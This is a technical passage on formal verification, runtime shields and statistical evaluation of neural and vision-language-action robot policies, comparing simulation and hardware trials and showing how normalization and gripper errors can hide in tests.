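The best recent evidence on complete control loops comes from another annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools applied to 12 mathematical models of systems with neural controllers. The table shows the computing time three of the tools needed for a proof.

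| System | State variables | Network layers | Motion covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | No proof |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 6.9 min | 2.2 min | No proof |
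| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | No proof | – | No proof |

None of the controllers in the competition has more than a thousand neurons. The quadrotor starts level. Along each axis, it starts within 0.4 meters of a given point and moves at up to 0.4 meters per second. CROWN-Reach had to divide these starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each starting position and velocity was 100 times smaller.

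The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained one on single states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast as the first.

A proof can be hard even when the problem has few state variables. Spacecraft docking has only four, but its safety rule compares the craft's speed with its distance from the other craft, both nonlinear functions of the state variables. No tool has solved it. In another problem, a cart balances a pole for 10 seconds with a new command every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis passes through the network 500 times. CORA could prove the property only for starting ranges 40% of their original size.

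The result can depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. For a single pendulum, the three tools in the table proved the property with a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. The fourth tool, immrax, which models a controller that responds continuously, found a violation. Such a proof would therefore also have to include the hold duration in Tai's manifest among its assumptions.

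The proof should also cover the conversion from network output to command. In one of the competition's systems, the command is the network's output minus 10, and the tools include that offset when they verify the system. For the docking problem, the developers built the conversions into the network as extra linear layers. Quantile decoding is also linear, so a developer could build a normalization record into a network the same way before verification. The proof would then cover the decoding, provided the robot loads the same record.

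A newer tool, CLIPPER, is faster on some large problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested it on versions of the previous year's competition problems in which time advances in steps. CLIPPER solved an airplane model with 12 state variables and the rotating body with six, both of which CORA left undecided. Results in stepped time apply only at the steps. A robot moving at 1 meter per second, with a step every 0.1 seconds, could pass through an obstacle 5 centimeters thick without being inside it at any step.

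### Why these methods do not reach VLAs

Manganaris and colleagues conclude that methods which propagate sets of states depend on accurate, deterministic models in particular formats. Researchers have mostly demonstrated these methods on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. They are considerably harder to apply to a robot arm that puts a bowl on a plate. The state has 26 variables, with a position and a speed for each of the arm's seven joints and 12 more variables for the bowl. The forces change abruptly when the gripper touches the bowl, and the friction is rarely known precisely. Because a VLA acts on images, the model would also have to predict what the cameras show in every state.

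Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, another approach in the survey, finds the states from which a robot can stay safe even against the worst disturbances. It traditionally calculates a value at every point on a grid of states. With 50 points per variable, a robot with six state variables needs about 16 billion points, and one with 26 would need about 10⁴⁴. Neural approximations avoid the grid but may be wrong between the states used to train them.

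Current robot policies are also hard to verify because they use transformers and diffusion models, while many verification tools accept only fairly shallow networks with simple building blocks. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees, such as probabilistic ones. Developers can also change the policy so that the part responsible for safety is small enough to verify.

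### FEARL's small safety module

Corsi and colleagues take this approach in FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), which splits the policy into two modules. A large Controller turns the camera image and the instruction into the context, a list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 units each, chooses the action based on the context and readings from safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner.

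A safety rule forbids certain actions for certain sensor readings, and it must hold for every possible context. For example, if a wall is close ahead, the safety module must not choose "forward", even if the Controller misclassifies the wall as open floor. Because the verifier doesn't need to analyze the Controller, developers can retrain the Controller without repeating the verification, as long as the safety module and the range of the context stay the same.

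The verifier, ε-ProVe, divides the possible inputs into boxes and certifies those that pass its check against the rules. When an input falls in a certified box, the robot carries out the policy's action unchanged. For any other input, a program called a shield checks the action and replaces it if a rule forbids it.

Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL on three simulated navigation tasks. In Playground, a disc moves around a flat arena. In the indoor task, a wheeled Stretch 2 robot uses 11 laser distance measurements, and its Controller is either custom or based on SmolVLA. In the outdoor task, the safety inputs are the position and heading of a four-legged Unitree GO2.

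| Task | Safety inputs + context | Certified volume | Verification time | Violations without shield | Success without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 + 64 | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% | 100% → 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 11 + 12 | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 + 16 | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 1.13% |
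| Outdoor | 3 + 128 | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 0.74% |

With the shield, no violations occurred in any task. Task success fell slightly in three cases, but it fell by 12 percentage points for the SmolVLA version, even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. An episode can last 500 steps, so at that rate the shield could replace five or six actions, and a few replacements may be enough to keep the robot from its goal.

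The certified volume does not predict how often the shield replaces the policy's actions. The SmolVLA version had a larger certified volume than the custom one, yet the shield replaced its actions nine times as often. Corsi and colleagues explain that the replacement rate also depends on how often the robot encounters uncertified inputs and proposes a forbidden action in response.

The certified volumes also need to be compared with a baseline. The outdoor rules forbid an action in exactly a quarter of all combinations of position and heading. If the certified volume is a share of the whole input domain, as the paper describes it, a network that broke every rule would still comply in the other 75%. Against that 75% baseline, 82.7% is modest. The baseline for Playground is 64%, so its 99.4% is more impressive.

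Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the indoor policy on a real Stretch 2 without retraining it. This version had no overhead view of the room, and ε-ProVe certified 77.1% of its input domain. In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, the success rate was the same, but the robot collided in 27.8% of episodes. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 18 episodes are too few to show that collisions are rare with the shield.

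The shield replaced 7.8% of actions on the real robot, far more than in simulation. One likely reason is that the real area measured only 2.5 by 1.8 meters, compared with 6 by 6 in the simulator, so the robot was more often close to a wall.

### How far FEARL's guarantee extends

FEARL's certificates are probabilistic. In the simulated tasks, the target is at least 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. The rule applies to "every possible context", but the evidence for it comes from random samples. If 0.5% of a box breaks a rule, 3,500 random points would all miss that region about once in 40 million attempts. For the real robot, Corsi and colleagues reduced the number of points to 100 and reported 97.6% confidence in the same 0.5% limit. But 100 random points would all miss a region of that size 61% of the time, so the 97.6% figure needs some justification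 beyond sampling.

A small share of the volume can still cause many violations if the robot often visits it. Corsi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the violation rate of the shielded policy:

violation rate ≤ ρ × d × certified volume

Here ρ is the 0.5% limit, and d is how many times as often the robot encounters its most common inputs as it would if its visits were spread evenly over the domain. For the custom indoor policy, the limit is 0.4% if d = 1. If the robot's visits are spread evenly over only one thousandth of the domain, d is 1,000 and the limit exceeds 100%, so it excludes nothing. Such concentration is likely with more than 20 input dimensions.

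Their limit on the loss in task performance is even weaker. For the same policy, the limit is at least 500 × 0.211 × 1, or about 106 reward points, although the best and worst possible episodes differ by only about 6 points. The measured results in the table are therefore more informative than either limit.

Even if a proof about single actions is certain, the robot moves safely only if the rules are adequate. Indoors, the rules forbid driving forward when the scanner measures 20 centimeters or less straight ahead. One forward command moves the robot at most 6.3 centimeters, so if it starts just outside this limit, it stops with at least 13.7 centimeters between the scanner and the wall. This barrier argument works for a wide, stationary wall if the robot's body extends less than 13.7 centimeters in front of the scanner.

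The argument fails for thin obstacles such as chair legs. The 11 laser rays are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 centimeters at a distance of 20 centimeters, so a thin leg can stand between two rays. As written, the rule for obstacles straight ahead seems to require short readings on three neighboring rays, so a leg that blocks only one ray would not trigger it. The rays cover only the area in front of the robot, and no rule prevents the robot from turning and hitting something behind it.

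The rules can also contradict each other. They forbid turning left or driving forward when obstacles are close on the left, and turning right or driving forward when obstacles are close on the right. The robot has no stop command, so if obstacles are close on both sides, the shield has no permitted action to substitute.

The guarantee also assumes correct sensor readings. When a laser ray returns no valid distance, the software on the real robot records 3 meters, the same value as for open space. A pane of glass that reflects too little light would therefore look like open space. Recording zero would be safer, although the robot would stand still more often. The laser scans about ten times per second, and the software averages three to five scans. If someone puts a foot 10 centimeters in front of the robot, an average over five scans stays above 20 centimeters until all five show the foot.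 That takes half a second, in which the robot travels 12.5 centimeters at its simulated top speed.

An error in the action interface after the safety module would also void the guarantee about the robot's motion, even though the proof about the module would still hold. The interface converts the module's "turn left" into a pair of wheel speeds, −5 and 5 radians per second. If the two speeds are swapped, the robot turns right, possibly into the obstacle that made the module choose left. Driving forward would still look normal because both wheels have the same speed.

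It is also unclear how well the design suits robot arms. All of FEARL's tests are navigation tasks with three or four possible actions. Putting a bowl on a plate requires continuous control of seven numbers, and nobody has shown that such a small final module can do this well. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet handle rules that depend on recognizing objects, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table.

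### Runtime checks for uncertified cases

An uncertified input may still be safe, because the verifier may have used bounds that were too loose, as in the interval calculation before the distances were split. Stopping the robot at every uncertified input would rule out much of what the policy can do. But during a run, the shield checks only one sensor reading and one proposed action at a time, so it can apply the rules directly without a proof about a whole set.

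This works for FEARL because its rules are explicit. Actions from a large VLA often have no complete set of rules to check against, so other runtime checks use weaker criteria. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tests whether a proposed motion is physically possible, for instance whether the robot could reach each predicted position in the time available. On recordings of a block-pushing task, the check stopped 87.7% of deliberately corrupted proposals and wrongly stopped 8.5% of normal ones. At these rates, if one proposal in 100 were invalid, about nine out of ten rejections would be mistaken. A simpler check based only on prediction error did better, stopping 89.2% of corrupted proposals and wrongly stopping 4.7% of normal ones. The paper states that passing the check does not imply safety, since a physically possible motion can still hit someone.

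*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to score each action chunk and requests a new chunk if the score is too low. Average success on LIBERO rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Scoring a chunk takes about 184 milliseconds, nearly four steps at LIBERO's rate of 20 per second. In a separate test, the network let through 2% of the invalid chunks. Because the network is a trained classifier, there is no proof that its errors will stay this rare in new situations.

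### Certificates that CertVLA issues during the run

Some runtime methods do issue certificates. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) protects VLAs against an attacker who places a misleading patch in the camera's view. The defense assumes a maximum patch size but no particular location or appearance. It uses a set of masks, each covering part of the image, chosen so that at least one completely hides a patch of the permitted size wherever it appears.

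Before each action chunk, the software covers part of the image with one mask and calculates the policy's actions. It then recalculates them with each mask in turn added as a second mask. If every result stays within a calibrated tolerance of the first actions, the software certifies the first actions and the robot carries them out. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so the certified actions are close to what the policy would have done on a clean image with the same two masks. If the comparison fails, the software tries a different first mask. With ten masks, this can require 110 or more runs of the network before the robot moves.

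A rollout receives a certificate only if every action chunk in it passes. The certificate holds whatever the patch looks like, but it guarantees only consistency with the policy's own behavior on masked images. CertVLA can therefore certify a rollout that knocks over the bowl, if the policy would do so without an attack. Lu and colleagues' proof that a certified rollout completes the task also assumes that the policy would succeed with two masks over a clean image.

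Lu and colleagues set the tolerance from recordings without an attack, so that the defense rejects no more than a chosen share of normal episodes. With a wider tolerance, the defense rejects fewer of these episodes, but the certified actions can differ more from the clean ones. An engineer can choose the masks and set the tolerance before the robot moves, but whether a run is certified depends on the images that arrive during it.

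## What tests in simulation and on hardware add

Engineers need rollouts to measure how often the robot will get the bowl onto the plate. Static checks can't determine this, because success depends partly on whether the policy recognizes the bowl in the current lighting, on the friction of the bowl's glaze and on how the policy responds to the results of its earlier actions. Unless the policy detects small errors and recovers from them, they can accumulate until it faces a situation unlike any in its training data.

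Rare mistakes add up over an episode, so a policy's success depends on how often it recovers from them. Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake at one step in a thousand and never recovers. Over the 280 steps of a LIBERO-Spatial episode, it would avoid such mistakes entirely in 0.999²⁸⁰, or 76%, of episodes. If it could recover from nine mistakes in ten, it would succeed in 97% of episodes. The two policies might look the same on recorded demonstrations, which rarely include the moments after a mistake.

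Recorded data do predict success to some extent. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), a study of ways to judge policies without running them, compared each policy's error on recorded actions with its score in rollouts. The correlation was −0.56, and the policy with the lowest error was not always the best. With only the error in critical parts of the motion counted, the correlation strengthened to −0.74, and the policy with the lowest error was the best every time. This measure helps in choosing which policy to test first, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

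### The bound from failure-free trials

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It then completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is improbable if p is large, so it is evidence that p is small. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

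The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 22 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 56 minutes |
| 59 | 4.95% | 66 minutes |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5.6 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 56 hours |

The times assume the pace of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with standardized real workspaces, which ran 180 trials of Pi0.5 in 202 minutes, including resets. A laboratory that rearranges a cluttered table by hand would probably need longer.

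The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the test procedure is. If the true failure rate were 5%, about one batch of 59 trials in 20 would still have no failures. An engineer who restarts the count after every failure will therefore eventually get 59 successes in a row from a policy that isn't good enough. To avoid this, the engineer has to fix the number of trials and the number of allowed failures beforehand. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 trials to support the same 5% bound.

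Independent trials are harder to arrange on a robot than in a simulator. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the general form of this bound to trained policies, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode. Real trials often share a setup or an operator, as *Physical AI* points out, so one favorable camera position can help all of them. Reusing objects causes the same problem. Suppose the 59 trials used only six bowls, and success depended entirely on the bowl. For a claim about bowls in general, there were only six independent trials, and the bound is 39%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) likewise says that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of rollouts.

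The bound no longer holds if the conditions change, because p is the failure rate under the tested conditions. A new gripper or normalization record gives a different p, and the old trials provide no information about it unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter. If only one deployed episode in ten happens under untested conditions, the policy might still fail in all of those, so the overall bound rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

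### Two models with nearly equal scores

Ide and colleagues measured how much the same model's success rate can change when one test condition changes. They used LIBERO-Object, which has ten tasks. In six of them, the item to be picked up is in exactly the same place in all 50 standard starting states. In the other four, its position varies by at most 1.9 centimeters.

Ide and colleagues moved the item by 4 to 12 centimeters, to five new positions per task, and tested each from 20 starting states with three random seeds. Because some of the new positions might have made the task impossible, they kept only the 27 of 50 at which a separate model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. The table gives the results with an execution horizon of 10.

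| Model | Standard positions | Moved positions |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| Pi0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |

Pi0.5 and X-VLA perform almost equally on the standard positions but differ by 67.3 percentage points on the positions selected with VLA-JEPA as the reference (the table's rounded figures give 67.4). That choice of reference might have favored models that resemble VLA-JEPA, but when Ide and colleagues selected positions with other models and thresholds, 90 of 92 differences between models kept their direction. On a fresh set of positions, the gap between Pi0.5 and X-VLA was 67.6 points (95% interval 64.8 to 70.4).

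A policy could do well on the standard positions by returning to a remembered place, although the experiment does not establish that X-VLA does this. Fine-tuning can produce the same pattern. After Ide and colleagues trained Pi0.5 further on one task, it still succeeded every time on the standard positions, but its success rate on the moved ones fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. The training had also recalculated the normalization statistics, so they repeated it with the original statistics. Large losses remained, so the new weights were at least partly responsible.

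Ide and colleagues list six items that should accompany any success rate. An engineer should also decide all six before the test, because choosing them after seeing the results makes it possible to pick whatever makes the policy look best.

| Item to fix | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Starting states and the weight of each task | X-VLA falls from 97.8% to 22.1% when the item moves |
| Exact instruction text | Two irrelevant words cost SmolVLA-LP 76 points on LIBERO-Object |
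| Execution horizon and actions per second | On a simulated WidowX arm, X-VLA scores 0% with a horizon of 5 and 94% with 30 |
| Action interface and time limit | Different decoding statistics took Pi0.5 from 93% to 46% on one task |
| Unit of randomness and pairing of trials | 59 trials with six bowls may count as six |
| Rule for choosing the checkpoint or settings | The best of ten checkpoints, each with a true rate of 50% and 20 trials, scores about 67% on average |

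The last two examples are calculations, and the others are Ide and colleagues' measurements. Changing the instruction text can even reverse which of two models scores higher. LIBERO-Plus, a perturbed version of the benchmark, appends its own settings to most instructions, so the model receives a string of numbers after the task. On the Object tasks, Pi0 beat SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points with this text but lost by 12.4 points without it.

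### Agreement between simulation and hardware

All of those results come from simulation, where a thousand trials are easy to run. Their value for a real robot depends on whether simulated and real trials give the same results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested this with five VLAs, nine tabletop tasks and three simulated benchmarks, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. The study varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects, and compared the five models' ranking in simulation with their ranking on the real robot. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

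| Benchmark | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.40 |

When the appearance changed, VLA-Arena ranked GR00T N1.7 fourth and Pi0-FAST, a variant of Pi0, second, but on the robot GR00T N1.7 came first and Pi0-FAST last. Some of this disagreement may be noise in the real results. With five real rollouts per task, each model had only 45 for each kind of change, so a measured success rate near 50% was uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Fine-tuning the models on a little data from REALM raised REALM's average correlation to 0.875.

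A simulator can also rank policies correctly but be far off on how often they succeed. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed two real tasks in simulation and put three policies in the right order on both, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Random guessing would order three policies correctly one time in six, so this is less impressive than the correlations suggest. Simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. The gap was much larger in *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes automatically. Pi0 stacked dishware in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones, though the order of the three policies was again correct. An engineer therefore can't get the real robot's failure rate by putting a simulated failure count into the bound above.

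#### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found a way to use simulated trials without trusting the simulator. They run the policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a random selection of those scenes on the robot. The estimate of real performance is

average simulated score over all scenes + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes.

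Suppose the average simulated score over 760 scenes is 0.60, and in 60 scenes run both in simulation and on hardware, the real score is 0.12 higher on average. The estimated average real score is then 0.72. Adding the 0.12 corrects for the simulator's average error, whatever its cause, and Badithela and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that is valid for any finite number of trials.

They tested the method on a Franka arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each analysis used 60 pairs and a 90% confidence level.

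| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained to pick up a tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Pi0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Pi0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the interval's width shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of its pairs averaged five real rollouts, so 60 pairs took 300 rollouts.

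The savings depend on the correlation because, with many simulated scenes, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between real and simulated scores. If σ_r and σ_s are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ is their correlation, the variance of the difference is

σ_r² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_rσ_s.

This is smaller than σ_r², the variance without a simulator, only if ρ exceeds σ_s/(2σ_r). If both scores have the same variance, the correlation must be above 0.5. Below that, even unlimited simulation makes the estimate less precise than one from the real trials alone.

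The guarantee also assumes that all the scenes are random draws from one population. Badithela and colleagues took the objects for the extra simulated scenes from a public library, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The assumption therefore holds only approximately in their experiment.

#### Different time limits

Results in simulation and on hardware may also differ because the tests themselves differ. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute, compares single-task policies with a general model trained on hundreds of tasks, before and after fine-tuning. The table gives success rates from about 200 simulated and 50 real rollouts per row.

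| Task | Policy | Simulation | Hardware | Hardware, simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the center of the table | Single-task | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| | General | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| | Fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Turn a mug the right way up | Single-task | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| | General | 48.5% | 56% | 28% |
| | Fine-tuned | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

On the mug task, the general model did best in simulation and worst on hardware. The simulator stopped every run after a fixed time. On hardware, human operators let the robot continue until it succeeded, got stuck or did something dangerous, so it had time to retry failed grasps. When the TRI team applied the simulator's time limit to the real runs, the mug results moved much closer to the simulated ones, but the general model still came last.

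On the kiwi task, the time limit accounts for most of the gap for the single-task and general policies, but not for the fine-tuned one, which still succeeded in 70% of real runs against 9% of simulated ones. The fine-tuned policy often failed to start moving in simulation but had almost no such delay on the robot. The team thinks the likely reason is that the simulated training data contained a larger share of recordings in which the arm barely moves. A filter for such moments at the start of demonstrations removed 11.7% of the simulated data and 3.3% of the real data. The comparison also doesn't isolate the simulator's effect, because the team trained the single-task and fine-tuned policies separately for simulation and hardware. Only the general policy was identical in both.

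### Randomized trials on real robots

The TRI team ran 1,800 rollouts in its hardware evaluation, grouped into bundles. In each bundle, every policy attempted the same arrangement of objects once. The policies ran in random order, which keeps a change in daylight, for example, from systematically favoring one of them. The person judging the result did not know which policy was running. Between attempts, the operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a transparent overlay of the intended scene.

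People also make mistakes when judging whether a rollout succeeded. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, which included some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases. That would matter little when comparing success rates of 44% and 82%, but it would be a serious problem for a claimed failure rate of 0.1%, because the judging errors could outnumber the failures.

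Fifty rollouts per task, policy and condition still leave a wide margin, about 14 points either way at a 50% success rate. The number needed depends on the question:

| Purpose | Trials needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Measure one success rate to within 10 points | About 100 | *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, *RoboLab* |
| Detect a 20-point difference with matched pairs | 57 pairs | *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* |
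| Distinguish 60% from 70% with independent trials | 356 per policy | *Physical AI* |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, notes that ten trials per task give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so it reports only totals over many tasks. Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials needed. They check the evidence after each trial and correct for the repeated checks, so the evaluator can stop early. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential tests need up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and that they reach decisions faster when the evaluator scores partial progress as well as success.

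After its evaluation, the TRI team discovered that a coding error had normalized some of the training data with the statistics of a different data source. Repeating the hardware trials was too expensive, so the team retested a corrected general model only in simulation. The correction made little difference under normal conditions, but with changed lighting, textures and cameras, the corrected model did better on 4 of 16 tasks. Comparing the statistics applied to each training example with those of its source would have exposed the error before any robot moved.

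#### A larger network of robots

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these hardware evaluations. It collected 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites in 41 days, about nine times the 612 in *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which seven universities ran. Up to 30 full-time operators did the work, for a total of at most 1,230 person-days. At each site, an evaluator made up a task and ran two systems on it, one after the other, without knowing which systems they were.

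Even that many trials did not settle every ranking. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites in half and ranked the systems separately in each half. For the Franka arm and a two-armed robot, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For the low-cost SO-101 arm the figure was 59%, when chance would give 50%. The ranking also depended on the test. Pi0.5 came last of five VLAs on the Franka arm without extra training, and first after each model had trained on 100 demonstrations per task.

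The systems completed 30.7% of attempts at the tasks that people rated easiest and 0.4% of attempts at the hardest. In a separate set of trials, evaluators stopped two models early for safety, one after a single attempt to put a cup in a drawer and the other after nine attempts to open a microwave. Nguyen and colleagues counted the remaining attempts as failures. That is a fair way to score competence, but a model that did nothing would also score 0%, so a safety assessment would have to report such stops separately.

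### Four faults compared

Suppose a robot that puts bowls on plates faces one of four problems: the software loads the wrong normalization record, the gripper command is reversed, a bowl is slippery, or a person reaches into the workspace but the training data contained no people.

| Fault | Static check | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong normalization record | Finds it and gives the size of the error | Shows lower success, if the loss is large enough | Same as simulation, but the robot may hit something |
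| Reversed gripper | Finds it if the written conventions differ | Finds it if the simulated gripper matches the real one | Finds it the first time the gripper opens or closes |
| Slippery bowl | Cannot find it | Finds it if the simulator includes low friction | Finds it if the testers use such a bowl |
| Unseen person | Can list the hazard and bound the commanded speed | Can rehearse it with a simulated person | Can measure stopping distance and contact force |

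The static check is far more sensitive to a wrong record than rollouts are. Tai showed that changing only the metadata key changes the decoded action exactly as the displacement formula predicts. In rollouts, the same fault appears only as a lower success rate. One of Ide and colleagues' substitutions lowered Pi0.5's success from 74% to 64%, and reliably detecting a drop of that size would take more than 300 trials with each record. But only rollouts could measure the ten-point loss. Tai's replays do not measure that loss on a real robot either, and Tai presents them as evidence about the interface, not as an estimate of a hardware failure rate.

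The slippery bowl is the reverse case, since no configuration file records the friction of its glaze. A simulation has to use an assumed value, and if that value is too high, even a million simulated trials will miss the fault. The scoring can also hide it. Badithela and colleagues gave a quarter of a point to a real grasp that slipped, but their scoring of simulated trials had no category for slipped grasps.

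If a robot completes 3,000 ordinary trials without a failure, but nobody reaches into its workspace during them, the 0.1% bound on its failure rate doesn't cover what happens when somebody does. A hazard analysis on paper is the most likely way to identify this problem. A formal proof could then cover the robot's response, provided a sensor detects the person and the rules include the case. On hardware, engineers should start with a dummy and a force sensor.

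#### Errors that cancel in a test

A test can also pass because the training software and the test software contain the same error. Suppose a script reverses the gripper values while preparing the training data, so the network learns to output 1 when the gripper should open. The simulator's interface uses the same script, so the simulated gripper opens on 1. The two reversals cancel, and the simulated robot picks up the bowl every time. The real gripper closes on 1, so on its first hardware run the robot closes its fingers above the bowl and opens them when it should grip.

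A wrong normalization record cancels in the same way. If the software prepares each recorded action a with the wrong values L′ and W′, the network learns to output z = (a − L′)/W′. Decoding with the same record gives

L′ + zW′ = a,

which is the right action for any L′ and any nonzero W′, as long as nothing clips the values in between. The robot works, and no rollout will reveal that the record is the wrong one. The trouble starts when someone notices the wrong name and loads the "correct" record, or shares the checkpoint with a laboratory that does.

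Such a test shows only that the two programs agree. More trials cannot reveal an error that both programs share, and neither can a comparison with the original code if the error began there. The engineer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the shared script, and for the gripper, a single close command sent to the real hardware is enough.
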